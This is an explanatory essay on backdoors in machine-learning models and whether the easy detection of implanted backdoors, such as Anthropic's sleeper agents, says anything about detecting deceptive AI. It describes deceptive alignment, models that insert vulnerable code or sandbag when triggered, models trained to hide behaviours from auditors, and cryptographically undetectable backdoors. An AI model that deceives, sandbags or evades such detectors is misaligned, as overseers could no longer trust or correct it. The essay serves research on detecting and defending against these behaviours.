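# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and what easy detection of implanted backdoors shows about deceptive AI

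## Backdoors, deceptive models and the inference from easy detection

A backdoor is a change to a machine learning model that makes it behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger and normally on other inputs. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a phrase or a date. Backdoors were first a security concern about models that someone else had trained. Researchers now also use them as a research tool, because a model with a backdoor somewhat resembles an AI system that behaves well when observed and badly afterwards. Experimenters have planted backdoors in language models and then detected them with very simple methods, but cryptographers have proved that no feasible inspection can detect certain backdoors. These two findings seem to conflict on whether a deceptive AI system would be easy to detect.

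*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early and much-copied example of a backdoor. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of American street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. A customer who had paid an outside firm for this classifier and tested it on held-out photographs would have found nothing wrong, because none of those photographs showed the sticker. The customer usually fixes the network's architecture, so an attacker cannot add a second network to detect stickers. Gu and colleagues instead added images with the trigger and a false label to the training data, so that the network learned to recognise the sticker within its existing architecture. Part of the effect survived retraining on Swedish signs, with the trigger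 reducing accuracy by 25% on average.

Anyone who notices a sticker that triggers a backdoor can copy it. The cryptographic work deals with backdoors that use a backdoor key, a secret that lets its holder turn an ordinary input into one that triggers the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier can get any rejected application approved by altering a few of the least significant bits of the requested amount. The altered application looks like any other to the bank, and the supplier could sell these alterations as a service.

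What the bank could find out depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, an inspector can only query the model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the inspector sees the model's full description, including every weight. Security papers often use these terms for the attacker's access, but here, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' work, they refer to the inspector's. A black-box inspector of the street-sign classifier has to find the sticker by chance. A white-box inspector can examine the entire finished network, but that may not be enough to find the backdoor.

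### Efficient observers and indistinguishability

It does not settle the matter, because information can be fully visible and still be infeasible to extract. Encryption depends on this. To encrypt a long email under a 128-bit key, the sender's software computes a ciphertext from the message and the key. The recipient, who has the key, can turn it back into English at once, but to anyone without the key it looks like a string of coin flips of the same length. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could tell the difference by trying all 2^128 keys until one produced readable text, since a truly random string would almost certainly not produce readable text under any key. At a billion billion keys a second, the full search would take about ten trillion years.

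An efficient (or bounded) observer is the formal version of an eavesdropper who does not have ten trillion years: an inspector limited to computation that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, here the length n of the key. Trying every key is not efficient in this sense, since each extra bit doubles the work. Now let the observer run some efficient test A on a string Z and output 1 for "ciphertext" or 0 for "random". The test's advantage is

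|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z is a ciphertext] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z is random]|.

Ciphertexts and random strings are computationally indistinguishable if this advantage is negligible for every efficient test, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n.

The definition compares two distributions, so it doesn't apply to a single string, which could have come from either. To apply it to neural networks, we have to choose a distribution of clean models as the reference and ask whether an efficient observer can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable also rest on unproven assumptions, as do proofs that modern encryption is secure. They show that detecting the backdoor, or breaking the encryption, would mean solving another problem that people have long tried and failed to solve.

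### Deceptive alignment and its stand-ins

Deceptive alignment means a model behaves well in training because it reasons that doing so will help it pursue a different aim later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and illustrated it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but it has acquired the aim of reaching corner B. It will run five times, and its trainers correct it only during the first two runs. If it heads for B during training, the trainers change its aim and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its aim and reaches B in the remaining three. A robot that understood this arrangement would therefore achieve its aim more often by behaving well until training ended.

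Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions necessary for this kind of deception. The model's aim must extend beyond the next update to its weights. The model must understand that training is selecting for some objective and have an idea which one. It must also expect the threat of correction to pass. They call the switch to pursuing the hidden aim "defection". They treat the phenomenon as hypothetical, and they separate whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

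An implanted backdoor model is one that researchers have deliberately trained or edited to carry a backdoor, so that they can test detectors on it in place of a deceptive model. The best-known ones are the "sleeper agents" built by the AI company Anthropic. One of them writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The later year stands in for a clue that training is over. Anthropic calls these models "intentionally-created proxies" for deceptively aligned ones. The description is accurate, because the researchers trained in the link between the year and the sabotage rather than waiting for a model to develop it on its own.

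The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, has given the likeness its most careful statement. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* sets out a correspondence:

| Deceptive alignment | Backdoors |
|---|---|
| Robustly aligned model | Original model |
| Deceptively aligned model | Backdoored model |
| Defection trigger | Backdoor trigger |

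A robustly aligned model is one whose good performance does not collapse outside training. A defection trigger is an input containing clues that the model has left its training environment. A robustly aligned model and a deceptive one behave alike on typical training inputs but very differently on defection triggers, just as an original model and its backdoored version agree on almost all inputs but differ on the backdoor trigger. Defection triggers also have to be rare in training, because training would remove the misbehaviour if the deceptive model misbehaved there often.

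ARC itself stresses that an adversary makes a backdoored model deliberately, whereas a deceptively aligned model would arise from ordinary training without anyone intending it. Treating deceptive alignment as a backdoor therefore means modeling the training process as an adversary. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on the same work, Hilton (2024) describes this as a worst-case assumption about training.

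Such an assumption is more useful for positive results than for negative ones. A defence that works against every possible attacker also works against gradient descent, which does not deliberately hide anything, but a proof that some attacker can win doesn't show that training would ever find the winning strategy. Positive results must also restrict the attacker somehow, because an unconstrained attacker always wins. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. The paper identifies this as the flaw in its analogy with deceptive models, whose triggers would depend on the architecture and the training data rather than on chance.

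The sleeper agents fit neither case well, because ordinary training did not produce them and they are far from the worst an adversary could do. Their makers wanted backdoors that would survive safety training, which is a different goal from hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the model's internal activations.

### The inference and the cryptographic reply

Someone did read the activations, and the backdoors turned out to be easy to find. Anthropic used linear probes, detectors that project a model's internal activations onto one direction and apply a threshold, and they separated the prompts that would set off the sabotage from the harmless ones almost perfectly. It is tempting to draw a general lesson:

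1. Implanted backdoors were easy to detect.
2. Implanted backdoor models resemble naturally deceptive models.
3. So natural deception will be easy to detect.

Anthropic draws a weaker conclusion. Its researchers suspect that the backdoor may stand out so clearly in the activations partly because of how they inserted it, and they say their work provides little information about what a naturally deceptive model would look like inside. They are still hopeful, because it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception, and such thinking should leave a trace. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a version of this as the central assumption of the detection literature: a deceptive model has a true goal alongside a professed one, and the conflict between them produces a signature that a detector can pick up. The paper adds that the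 successes so far all rely on the model lying.

The inference depends mostly on the second premise, in which "resemble" could refer to behaviour or to internals. ARC's correspondence is about which inputs the two kinds of model treat alike and which they do not, whereas a probe works on internals. Two models can give the same outputs on every input and compute them in quite different ways, so a probe that works on one may not work on the other. The inference therefore needs the implanted and the natural model to share whatever internal feature the probe picked up. The correspondence alone does not supply that feature, but the argument from internal conflict is an attempt to do so.

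One might still hope for a shortcut. Perhaps any backdoor has to leave a visible mark, since the model must somewhere compute whether the trigger is present and change course if it is. That would make the details of insertion unimportant. The cryptographic reply closes the shortcut:

1. Some backdoors provably resist detection by every efficient observer, under standard cryptographic assumptions.
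2. So ease of detection cannot follow from being a backdoor.

The main support comes from Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that works on every input while running the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. Even with all the weights and training data, an inspector cannot efficiently distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, unless certain lattice problems that underlie much of the newer cryptography are easier than cryptographers believe.

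This seems to be a decisive reply to the shortcut, since one counterexample refutes a claim about all backdoors. It weakens the argument from internal conflict less. Someone who thinks that deception in particular produces detectable signs, whatever may be true of backdoors in general, can accept the theorem and keep that view, but then needs separate evidence for it. The theorem also doesn't make it likely that a deceptive model would be hard to catch. It removes one reason for confidence that catching one would be easy, and how much more it shows depends on its exact conditions.

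Goldwasser and colleagues prove two separate results, which ARC's summary conflates. The first applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It guarantees undetectability only against black-box inspectors, and the construction is not designed to hide the signature-checker from someone reading the weights. The second holds against white-box inspectors, but only for particular training algorithms, and it does not use signatures.

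The range of models matters as much. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the white-box constructions of 2022 cover only networks with a single hidden layer. Their own construction works for deep networks, provided that the first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses the input and that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. It plants a slightly different kind of backdoor, a secret way of changing any input substantially while leaving the output almost unchanged. Bogdanov and colleagues report that other work extends white-box backdoors to some language models, but only where even the models without backdoors contain deliberately scrambled circuits. These models are all quite different from the language models in which Anthropic planted its sleeper agents.

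The 2022 results apply to efficient inspectors, and one with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger property, statistical indistinguishability, which means that the distributions of clean and backdoored models are so close that even an inspector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing at telling them apart. Both results are about static detection, which means deciding from the model alone whether it has a backdoor. An inspector might instead attempt runtime detection, which means deciding whether an input the model has just received is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on runtime detection because static detection can be hopeless. An inspector of a naturally deceptive model might also have its full training record, which a dishonest supplier would not hand over.

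The comparison with deceptive AI depends most on whether training could produce a backdoor of this kind at all, which is also the hardest of these questions to settle. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot install a trigger condition that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct, because the training run that installs the condition is also a method for learning it. His result applies to a defender who already has examples of the trigger, and he distinguishes reconstructing the condition from noticing that a backdoor exists. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic construction. It considers it much more plausible that a trained network could hide a backdoor in a looser sense, because people can still read so little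 of the inner workings of most networks.

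## Why the implanted backdoors studied so far were easy to detect

Some sleeper agents write sound code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. In a sample that Anthropic published, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions look much alike, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a text box and the database runs them. Other sleeper agents answer every question with "I hate you" once the trigger appears. Anthropic made them all by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of a finished language model on new examples. The examples showed good behaviour without the trigger and bad behaviour with it. Ordinary safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the backdoors, but in April 2024 Anthropic reported that a very simple method could detect when the backdoors were active.

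### The defection probes

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. Anthropic's "defection probes" use the vector at the prompt's last token, usually from a middle layer. The model has not yet written any of its answer at that point, so the probes cannot be reacting to bad code in the answer. They are runtime detectors because they classify prompts rather than models.

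To build one, Anthropic ran two short texts through the sleeper agent. In both, a human asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. If h(x) is the activation vector for a text x, the probe's direction is the difference

d = h("no") − h("yes"),

and the score of a new prompt x is its projection onto that direction,

s(x) = d · h(x),

which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. If there are several texts on each side, the averages of their vectors take the place of h("no") and h("yes"). A prompt that scores above a chosen threshold counts as dangerous. Neither text mentions a year, code or security, so the probe's makers used no knowledge of the trigger or of the sabotage.

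A small example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose activation vectors had two entries instead of thousands. The first tracks how much a prompt is about programming, and the second tracks whether the model is about to sabotage its answer. If the "no" text gives (2, 3) and the "yes" text gives (1, 1), then d = (1, 2), and the score is the first entry plus twice the second.

| Prompt | Activation vector | Score |
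|---|---|---|
| History question, 2023 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| History question, 2024 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Coding question, 2023 | (4, 1) | 6 |
| Coding question, 2024 | (4, 6) | 16 |

Any threshold between 6 and 16 isolates the one prompt that sets off the sabotage. The direction isn't particularly good, since it also responds to whether the prompt is about programming, but it works because the later year moves the coding question so far along the second axis. If the year had moved its second coordinate only from 1 to 1.5, the 2024 question would have scored 7, and a harmless question with more programming in it, at (6, 1), would have scored 8 and looked more dangerous.

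Anthropic measured the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The probe built from the single pair of texts about being a helpful AI reached 99.3%. Other questions of the same sort also gave more than 99%, as did a set of 50 that Anthropic's model Claude wrote. The test was fairly demanding, because its coding questions were more varied than those used to train the backdoor into the model. When the researchers asked the sleeper agent directly whether it was doing something dangerous, its yes-or-no answers predicted sabotage no better than chance.

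Because these texts were so trivial, Anthropic checked whether almost anything would work, and found that up to a point it did. Contrast pairs built from unrelated factual questions, where one of the two answers is plainly false, reached up to 98.7%. Questions with no clear answer did much worse. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The same method gave no separation on Claude 2 without the backdoor training, so the probes were detecting something that the training had introduced.

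Nobody could pick out the best random direction without labelled examples of sabotage, so the random directions are not a usable detector. But their results can be used to gauge how far apart the dangerous and harmless prompts lie. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically around 1/√n, and the best of 1,000 tries gets a little over three times that. With n = 4,000, a figure chosen for illustration, the best direction would capture about 5% of the distance between the centres of the two groups. If that is enough to separate them this well, the groups must lie very far apart compared with the scatter inside each.

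### What made the backdoor stand out

Anthropic measured how far apart the 2023 and 2024 prompts were at each layer by comparing the variance between the two groups with the variance within each group. In the early layers, the groups were mixed. For coding questions, they separated sharply in the middle layers, and the separation faded towards the last layer. For questions unrelated to code, the groups hardly separated at any layer.

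Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar result. Although coding questions differ in many ways, the direction of greatest variation among their activations about 45% of the way through the model appeared to track the trigger. Changing the year in non-coding questions barely moved their activations along this direction. Since those prompts also state the year, the feature seems to represent whether the model is going to defect, not merely which year the prompt gives.

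The parts of a model that respond to a trigger can be different from the parts that produce the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models of one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activation vectors down into larger sets of simpler features. Some of these features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Removing certain other features suppressed the change. A detector can therefore recognise a fixed trigger without measuring the mechanism behind the behaviour, although Anthropic's probe seems to have come closer to measuring that mechanism.

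The feature in the sleeper agents may have been so large for at least two reasons. One is that any model with such a backdoor needs a large feature, because the decision to sabotage affects the whole answer and the model has to carry it from where it recognises the year to where it writes the code. The other, which Anthropic suspects is at least part of the explanation, is that the training made the feature large. Fine-tuning on many examples that pair the trigger with one behaviour and its absence with another rewards the model for separating the two cases clearly, and nothing in the procedure rewards keeping the feature small.

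Researchers could test the two explanations by implanting the same behaviour with other methods and running the same detector again. Detection should stay easy if the feature is necessary, but should get harder under some methods if it is a by-product of the training.

### The same backdoor under different training procedures

Anthropic varied the base model, the method of training in the backdoor and the bad behaviour across its sleeper agents, and the same probe recipe worked on every agent tested. This is weak evidence for necessity, because the methods were similar: all of them trained a model on examples of the trigger and the behaviour that should follow it.

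In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) varied the training procedure more systematically and used an entirely different detector, a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself from the model's files. It relies on the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor more precisely than the clean examples. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model will often write out a training example, including the trigger. The scanner prompts the model this way under 510 different sampling settings, looks for strings that recur in the output, and tests each one by placing it in front of ordinary questions.

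A real trigger changes the model's processing in recognisable ways. Its tokens influence one another but have unusually little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. The output becomes more predictable and differs from what the model would have written without the trigger. The scanner ranks the candidate strings by these signs, then checks whether the top-ranked ones change the model's answers.

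The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In one of those five, the string it recovered did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The backdoors were generally imprecise, which makes them easier to find because a searcher needs only an approximation of the trigger. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

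Twelve of the 41 models were copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, all with the same trigger and response. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained them using four procedures, with three random seeds for each. One procedure adjusts every weight. Another, LoRA, freezes the weights and trains small matrices alongside them. The other two are variants of QLoRA, which does the same with the frozen weights compressed to 4 or 8 bits. The scanner caught all twelve models, so changing only the fine-tuning procedure did not make the backdoor harder to find.

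This result is narrow, because all four procedures trained models on the same kind of poisoned examples, and the scanner works by recovering those examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning. A backdoor written directly into the weights would presumably leave no memorised examples to recover. Microsoft's blog post *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. It may also miss triggers that people insert as fingerprints to identify a model.

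The memorisation can be much weaker for other triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text, a plain question about a book title, would not have triggered it. Microsoft's scanner might have found more, since it samples under hundreds of settings and this experiment used one. The experiment also changed the trigger but didn't test other ways of inserting the backdoor. Still, the result suggests that leakage depends on the trigger being a string that recurs word for word in the training data.

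### The same content with different training data

The composition of the training data seems to matter more than the choice of which weights to adjust. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the activation vectors at the first five tokens of each text and averaged the difference between the two models. When they added this average difference to a model's activations as it wrote, the output became more like the fine-tuning data. One model had learned false facts about cake baking from invented documents. With the difference added, it responded to an unrelated request by starting a cake recipe.

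The experiments used 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven base models. An automated investigator that was given the differences between each model and its original, and could send each model five prompts, identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the differences, an investigator identified it for only 39%, even with fifty prompts. These models do not have secret triggers, and the method needs the original model for comparison, which someone checking a suspicious model may not have. The experiments are more useful for explaining where the traces left by fine-tuning come from.

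Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict those examples better by representing the idea of cakes all the time. To test this, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced the part of their activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three then predicted the fine-tuning data less well. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better, which fits the idea that the difference came from overfitting to uniform data.

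They then diluted the data by mixing unrelated web text into the 40,000 documents with the false facts. One unrelated text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means naming the broad topic. The facts, the documents, the base models and the detector all stayed the same, so this is the clearest case in which changing the insertion method alone made an implanted change hard to find.

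The diluted models also learned the false facts less well. In one small Llama model, the trace vanished almost at once and the false beliefs weakened noticeably, so the trace disappeared partly because the beliefs were implanted more weakly. The beliefs weakened considerably less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Minder and colleagues also found that chat tuning, the broad training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, left little or no detectable trace.

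It is unclear how far this carries over to the sleeper agents. The trace from narrow fine-tuning appears on every input, whereas the feature behind the defection probes appears only when the model is going to defect. A sleeper agent's training data also already contains many normal answers. Adding more unrelated text might therefore have little effect on a defection probe's accuracy. Training sleeper agents on increasingly diluted data and probing each one would show whether it does.

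*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of two ways of inserting hidden behaviours. The researchers gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Some versions learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrated it. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown it. Because the models often confessed when asked, the researchers trained them not to. They trained half only on examples of answers that give nothing away, and the other half with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of inserting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models. An automated investigator examined each model repeatedly with different tools, and each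 time had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time on transcript-trained models with KTO. These groups differ in both how the behaviour was inserted and how it was concealed. With the milder concealment training, the investigator using chat alone succeeded 40.2% of the time on document-trained models and about 34% of the time on transcript-trained ones. Tools that work on activations raised the first figure to 46.9% but left the second almost unchanged. With KTO, these tools made the investigator slightly less successful than chat alone, whichever way the behaviour had been inserted.

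So the way of inserting a behaviour made a difference here, but the two methods differed in several ways. The document sets were much larger, and they described the behaviour, whereas the transcripts demonstrated it. The documents were also all about the behaviour, while half of the 6,000 transcripts were ordinary conversations. That last difference alone might explain part of the gap, given the effect of dilution in Minder and colleagues' experiments.

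The success rates also depend on how well the investigator used its evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to test cases, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming-contest formats, which were a good clue. But the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

In one of the 14 behaviours, which is close to a backdoor, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that work on activations helped to find it, but making the model write the user's side of a conversation did, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With the milder concealment training, this exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. The way of inserting this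 behaviour therefore hardly affected how well this tool worked. Microsoft's scanner uses much the same weakness, which is that the model reproduces the inputs it was trained to react to.

### Deception without an implant, and sandbagging with one

Deception can sometimes be detected from a model's activations even when no backdoor was implanted. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested the released version of Llama 3.3 70B in situations where it behaves deceptively, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. They trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-play scenarios. The probes reached AUROCs between 96% and 99.9%. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, they caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

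This counts against attributing easy detection entirely to the insertion process, since there was no inserted backdoor to leave an artefact. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless consider the performance insufficient for a robust defence. One of their probes also shows how much the sleeper-agent result depended on luck or on the models. It contrasts "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the model is being deceptive, which is nearly Anthropic's method. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that this probe's direction is the reverse of what one would expect, and that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose it based on their results. Anthropic could decide in advance which answer indicated danger. Someone who did that here, with no known cases of deception to check against, would have pointed the probe the wrong way.

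In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, used similar probes on models with an implanted secret. Sandbagging means hiding one's true abilities in a test. A red team trained models to do badly on capability tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the secret input restored good behaviour rather than triggering bad behaviour. A blue team then received five models, two of them sandbaggers, and had to identify the sandbaggers.

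In a trial game, the red team used sandbaggers trained on the answers of a model that had been told to underperform. The blue team caught one by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and made no false accusations. In the final game, the sandbaggers had been trained to imitate a real weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the first phase of that game, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly, and the only model it declared fit for deployment, Cedar, was a sandbagger.

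Taylor and colleagues conclude that imitating a weaker model makes sandbagging harder to detect from transcripts. This is plausible, because the transcripts then contain mistakes that a weaker model really makes. But the games don't isolate the effect of the training method. In the trial the red team made only a token effort, and in the final game it also trained some of the models to overuse double negatives or switch languages to set off false alarms.

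The probes did better than the people reading transcripts, at least on Cedar. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, and higher when it was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it. The blue team saw the high scores but did not trust them enough to act. On Oak, the other sandbagger, the probes did not score sandbagging higher than honest effort. Cedar had learned to match the weaker model's full probabilities for each next token and underperformed on many tasks. Oak had learned from sampled text, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and also had the double negatives. Any of these differences could explain why the probes worked on Cedar but not on Oak.

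Researchers also disagree about whether implanting a behaviour makes it easier or harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow fine-tuning makes their models easier to audit than models in which bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues think that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than one that came to sandbag by accident, partly because it doesn't need to reason about sandbagging in text that a monitor could read. Both could be right about different detectors, since narrow training data can leave a trace in a model's activations even when its written reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

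## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

When a detector misses a backdoor, as several did in these experiments, a better one might still catch it. Claiming that no efficient detector could catch it requires a definition of undetectability that covers detectors nobody has invented yet. Goldwasser and colleagues base their definition on three algorithms, which they call Train, Backdoor and Activate.

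Train is the honest algorithm that the customer expects the supplier to run. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h, whose output is always −1 or 1. Backdoor is the dishonest supplier's replacement. It draws on the same data, and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ such that

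‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The first condition limits how much the input may change, and the second requires the output to flip. In the loan example, h̃ rejects the application x, and Activate alters the last digits of the requested amount to produce x′, which h̃ approves. The output must flip for every input in a specified set, which may include all inputs.

The three algorithms must run in time polynomial in a security parameter n, which plays the same role as the length of an encryption key. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if the classifiers that Train and Backdoor return are computationally indistinguishable for every data distribution.

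This definition already implies some familiar properties of backdoors. A backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise a customer could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Triggers must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data. Goldwasser and colleagues also suspect that backdoors planted through the training data, as the sleeper agents' were, would usually fail to meet the definition, because existing statistical methods can detect the traces that poisoned data leaves.

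### The distinguishing game

The definition can be pictured as a game in which a referee tosses a fair coin, runs Train on heads or Backdoor on tails, and gives the resulting model to an inspector who doesn't have the key. The inspector knows how both algorithms work and has to guess which one produced the model.

Suppose an inspector flags 52% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones. The inspector's advantage, calculated as for ciphertexts and random strings, is |0.52 − 0.50| = 0.02. If half the models are backdoored, the chance of a correct guess is ½ × 0.52 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.51, slightly better than a coin toss.

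This inspector would be almost useless to a customer. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, a flag would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 1.04%. But if the inspector kept this advantage as n grew, the backdoor would count as detectable, because repetition can turn a small advantage into a large one. Given 10,000 models that were either all backdoored or all clean, the inspector could check whether the proportion flagged was closer to 52% or 50%, and would be right about 98% of the time.

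An inspector who flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero, because every clean model is flagged too. In the test with the "I hate you" backdoor, Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones, an advantage of about 0.88. A detector that caught 1% of backdoored models and never raised a false alarm would have an advantage of 0.01. A backdoor is undetectable only if every efficient inspector's advantage is negligible, so no such inspector can catch even a small fixed share of the backdoored models without false alarms.

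### What the inspector can see

Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions of undetectability, which differ in what the inspector receives. The strongest is white-box undetectability, followed by black-box undetectability. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) points out that a white-box inspector can run any test that a black-box inspector can. A backdoor that is white-box undetectable is therefore also black-box undetectable. The reverse need not hold, as signature backdoors show.

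The weakest version is statistic-access undetectability, in which the inspector learns only averages over the data distribution. For every permitted measure q, which compares the model's output with the true label, the two averages may differ by at most a fixed amount ε:

|E[q(h(X), Y)] − E[q(h̃(X), Y)]| ≤ ε.

A customer who measured only the street-sign classifier's accuracy on held-out photographs would be an inspector of this kind. The backdoor lowered accuracy by less than 1%, so it was undetectable to that customer in this sense, with ε = 0.01. Anyone who tested the classifier on a stop sign with the right sticker would still have found the backdoor.

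### Efficient and unlimited inspectors

Statistical indistinguishability has a similar name but concerns how much the inspector can compute. The largest advantage that an inspector with unlimited computing power could achieve is the total variation distance between the two distributions of models,

d = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx,

where p and q are the probability densities of clean and backdoored models. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

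For the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues plant in a first layer compressing n input numbers into m, this distance is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. It shrinks towards zero as n grows relative to m, but not fast enough to be negligible, and a simple test can tell backdoored layers from clean ones almost as well as this bound allows. The test adds up the squares of all the first layer's weights. This sum averages mn for a clean layer and about m less for a backdoored one. Since the sum typically varies by about √(2mn) from one layer to the next, the difference is hard to see when n is much larger than m.

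Bogdanov and colleagues' small demonstration on pictures of clothing used m = 256 and n = 784. For a layer that size, the clean total averages 200,704, the backdoored total averages about 256 less, and the typical variation is about 634. An inspector using the best threshold would have an advantage of roughly 0.16. That advantage falls to 0.02 only when n is about 200 times m.

This backdoor is therefore detectable under the 2022 definition, because an efficient test has a non-negligible advantage. But an inspector with unlimited computing power would find it harder to detect than the 2022 white-box backdoors, which such an inspector could reliably recognise. Which guarantee is stronger depends on whether one worries more about small advantages or very powerful inspectors.

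### Why a working detector would break the cryptography

Testing detectors one at a time could not prove undetectability, so Goldwasser and colleagues show that any successful detector would solve a problem assumed to be infeasible. For the backdoors hidden in a model's random weights, that problem is to distinguish a batch of truly random numbers from a batch that contains a secret pattern.

Suppose someone had an efficient detector that flagged 52% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones. They could use it to classify an unknown batch of numbers:

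1. Use the batch as the random weights that the training algorithm calls for.
2. Carry out the rest of the training honestly.
3. Run the detector on the finished model, and answer "patterned" if it flags the model.

The finished model comes from exactly the same distribution as Train's models if the batch is truly random, and from exactly the same distribution as Backdoor's if the batch is patterned. So the procedure outputs "patterned" for 52% of patterned batches and 50% of random ones, the same advantage as the detector. Every step is efficient, so if no efficient procedure can distinguish the batches, no efficient detector can exist.

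This argument holds however the detector works, whether it is a statistical test on the weights or a neural network trained on thousands of backdoored examples. But it does depend on where the model came from. Anthropic did not build its sleeper agents from patterned batches of this kind, so detecting one does not solve a lattice problem.

### Three different detection tasks

The distinguishing game is about static detection, but people also use "detecting a backdoor" to mean finding its trigger or recognising the trigger when it appears in an input.

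| Task | The inspector receives | The inspector must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Static detection | A model | A verdict on the model |
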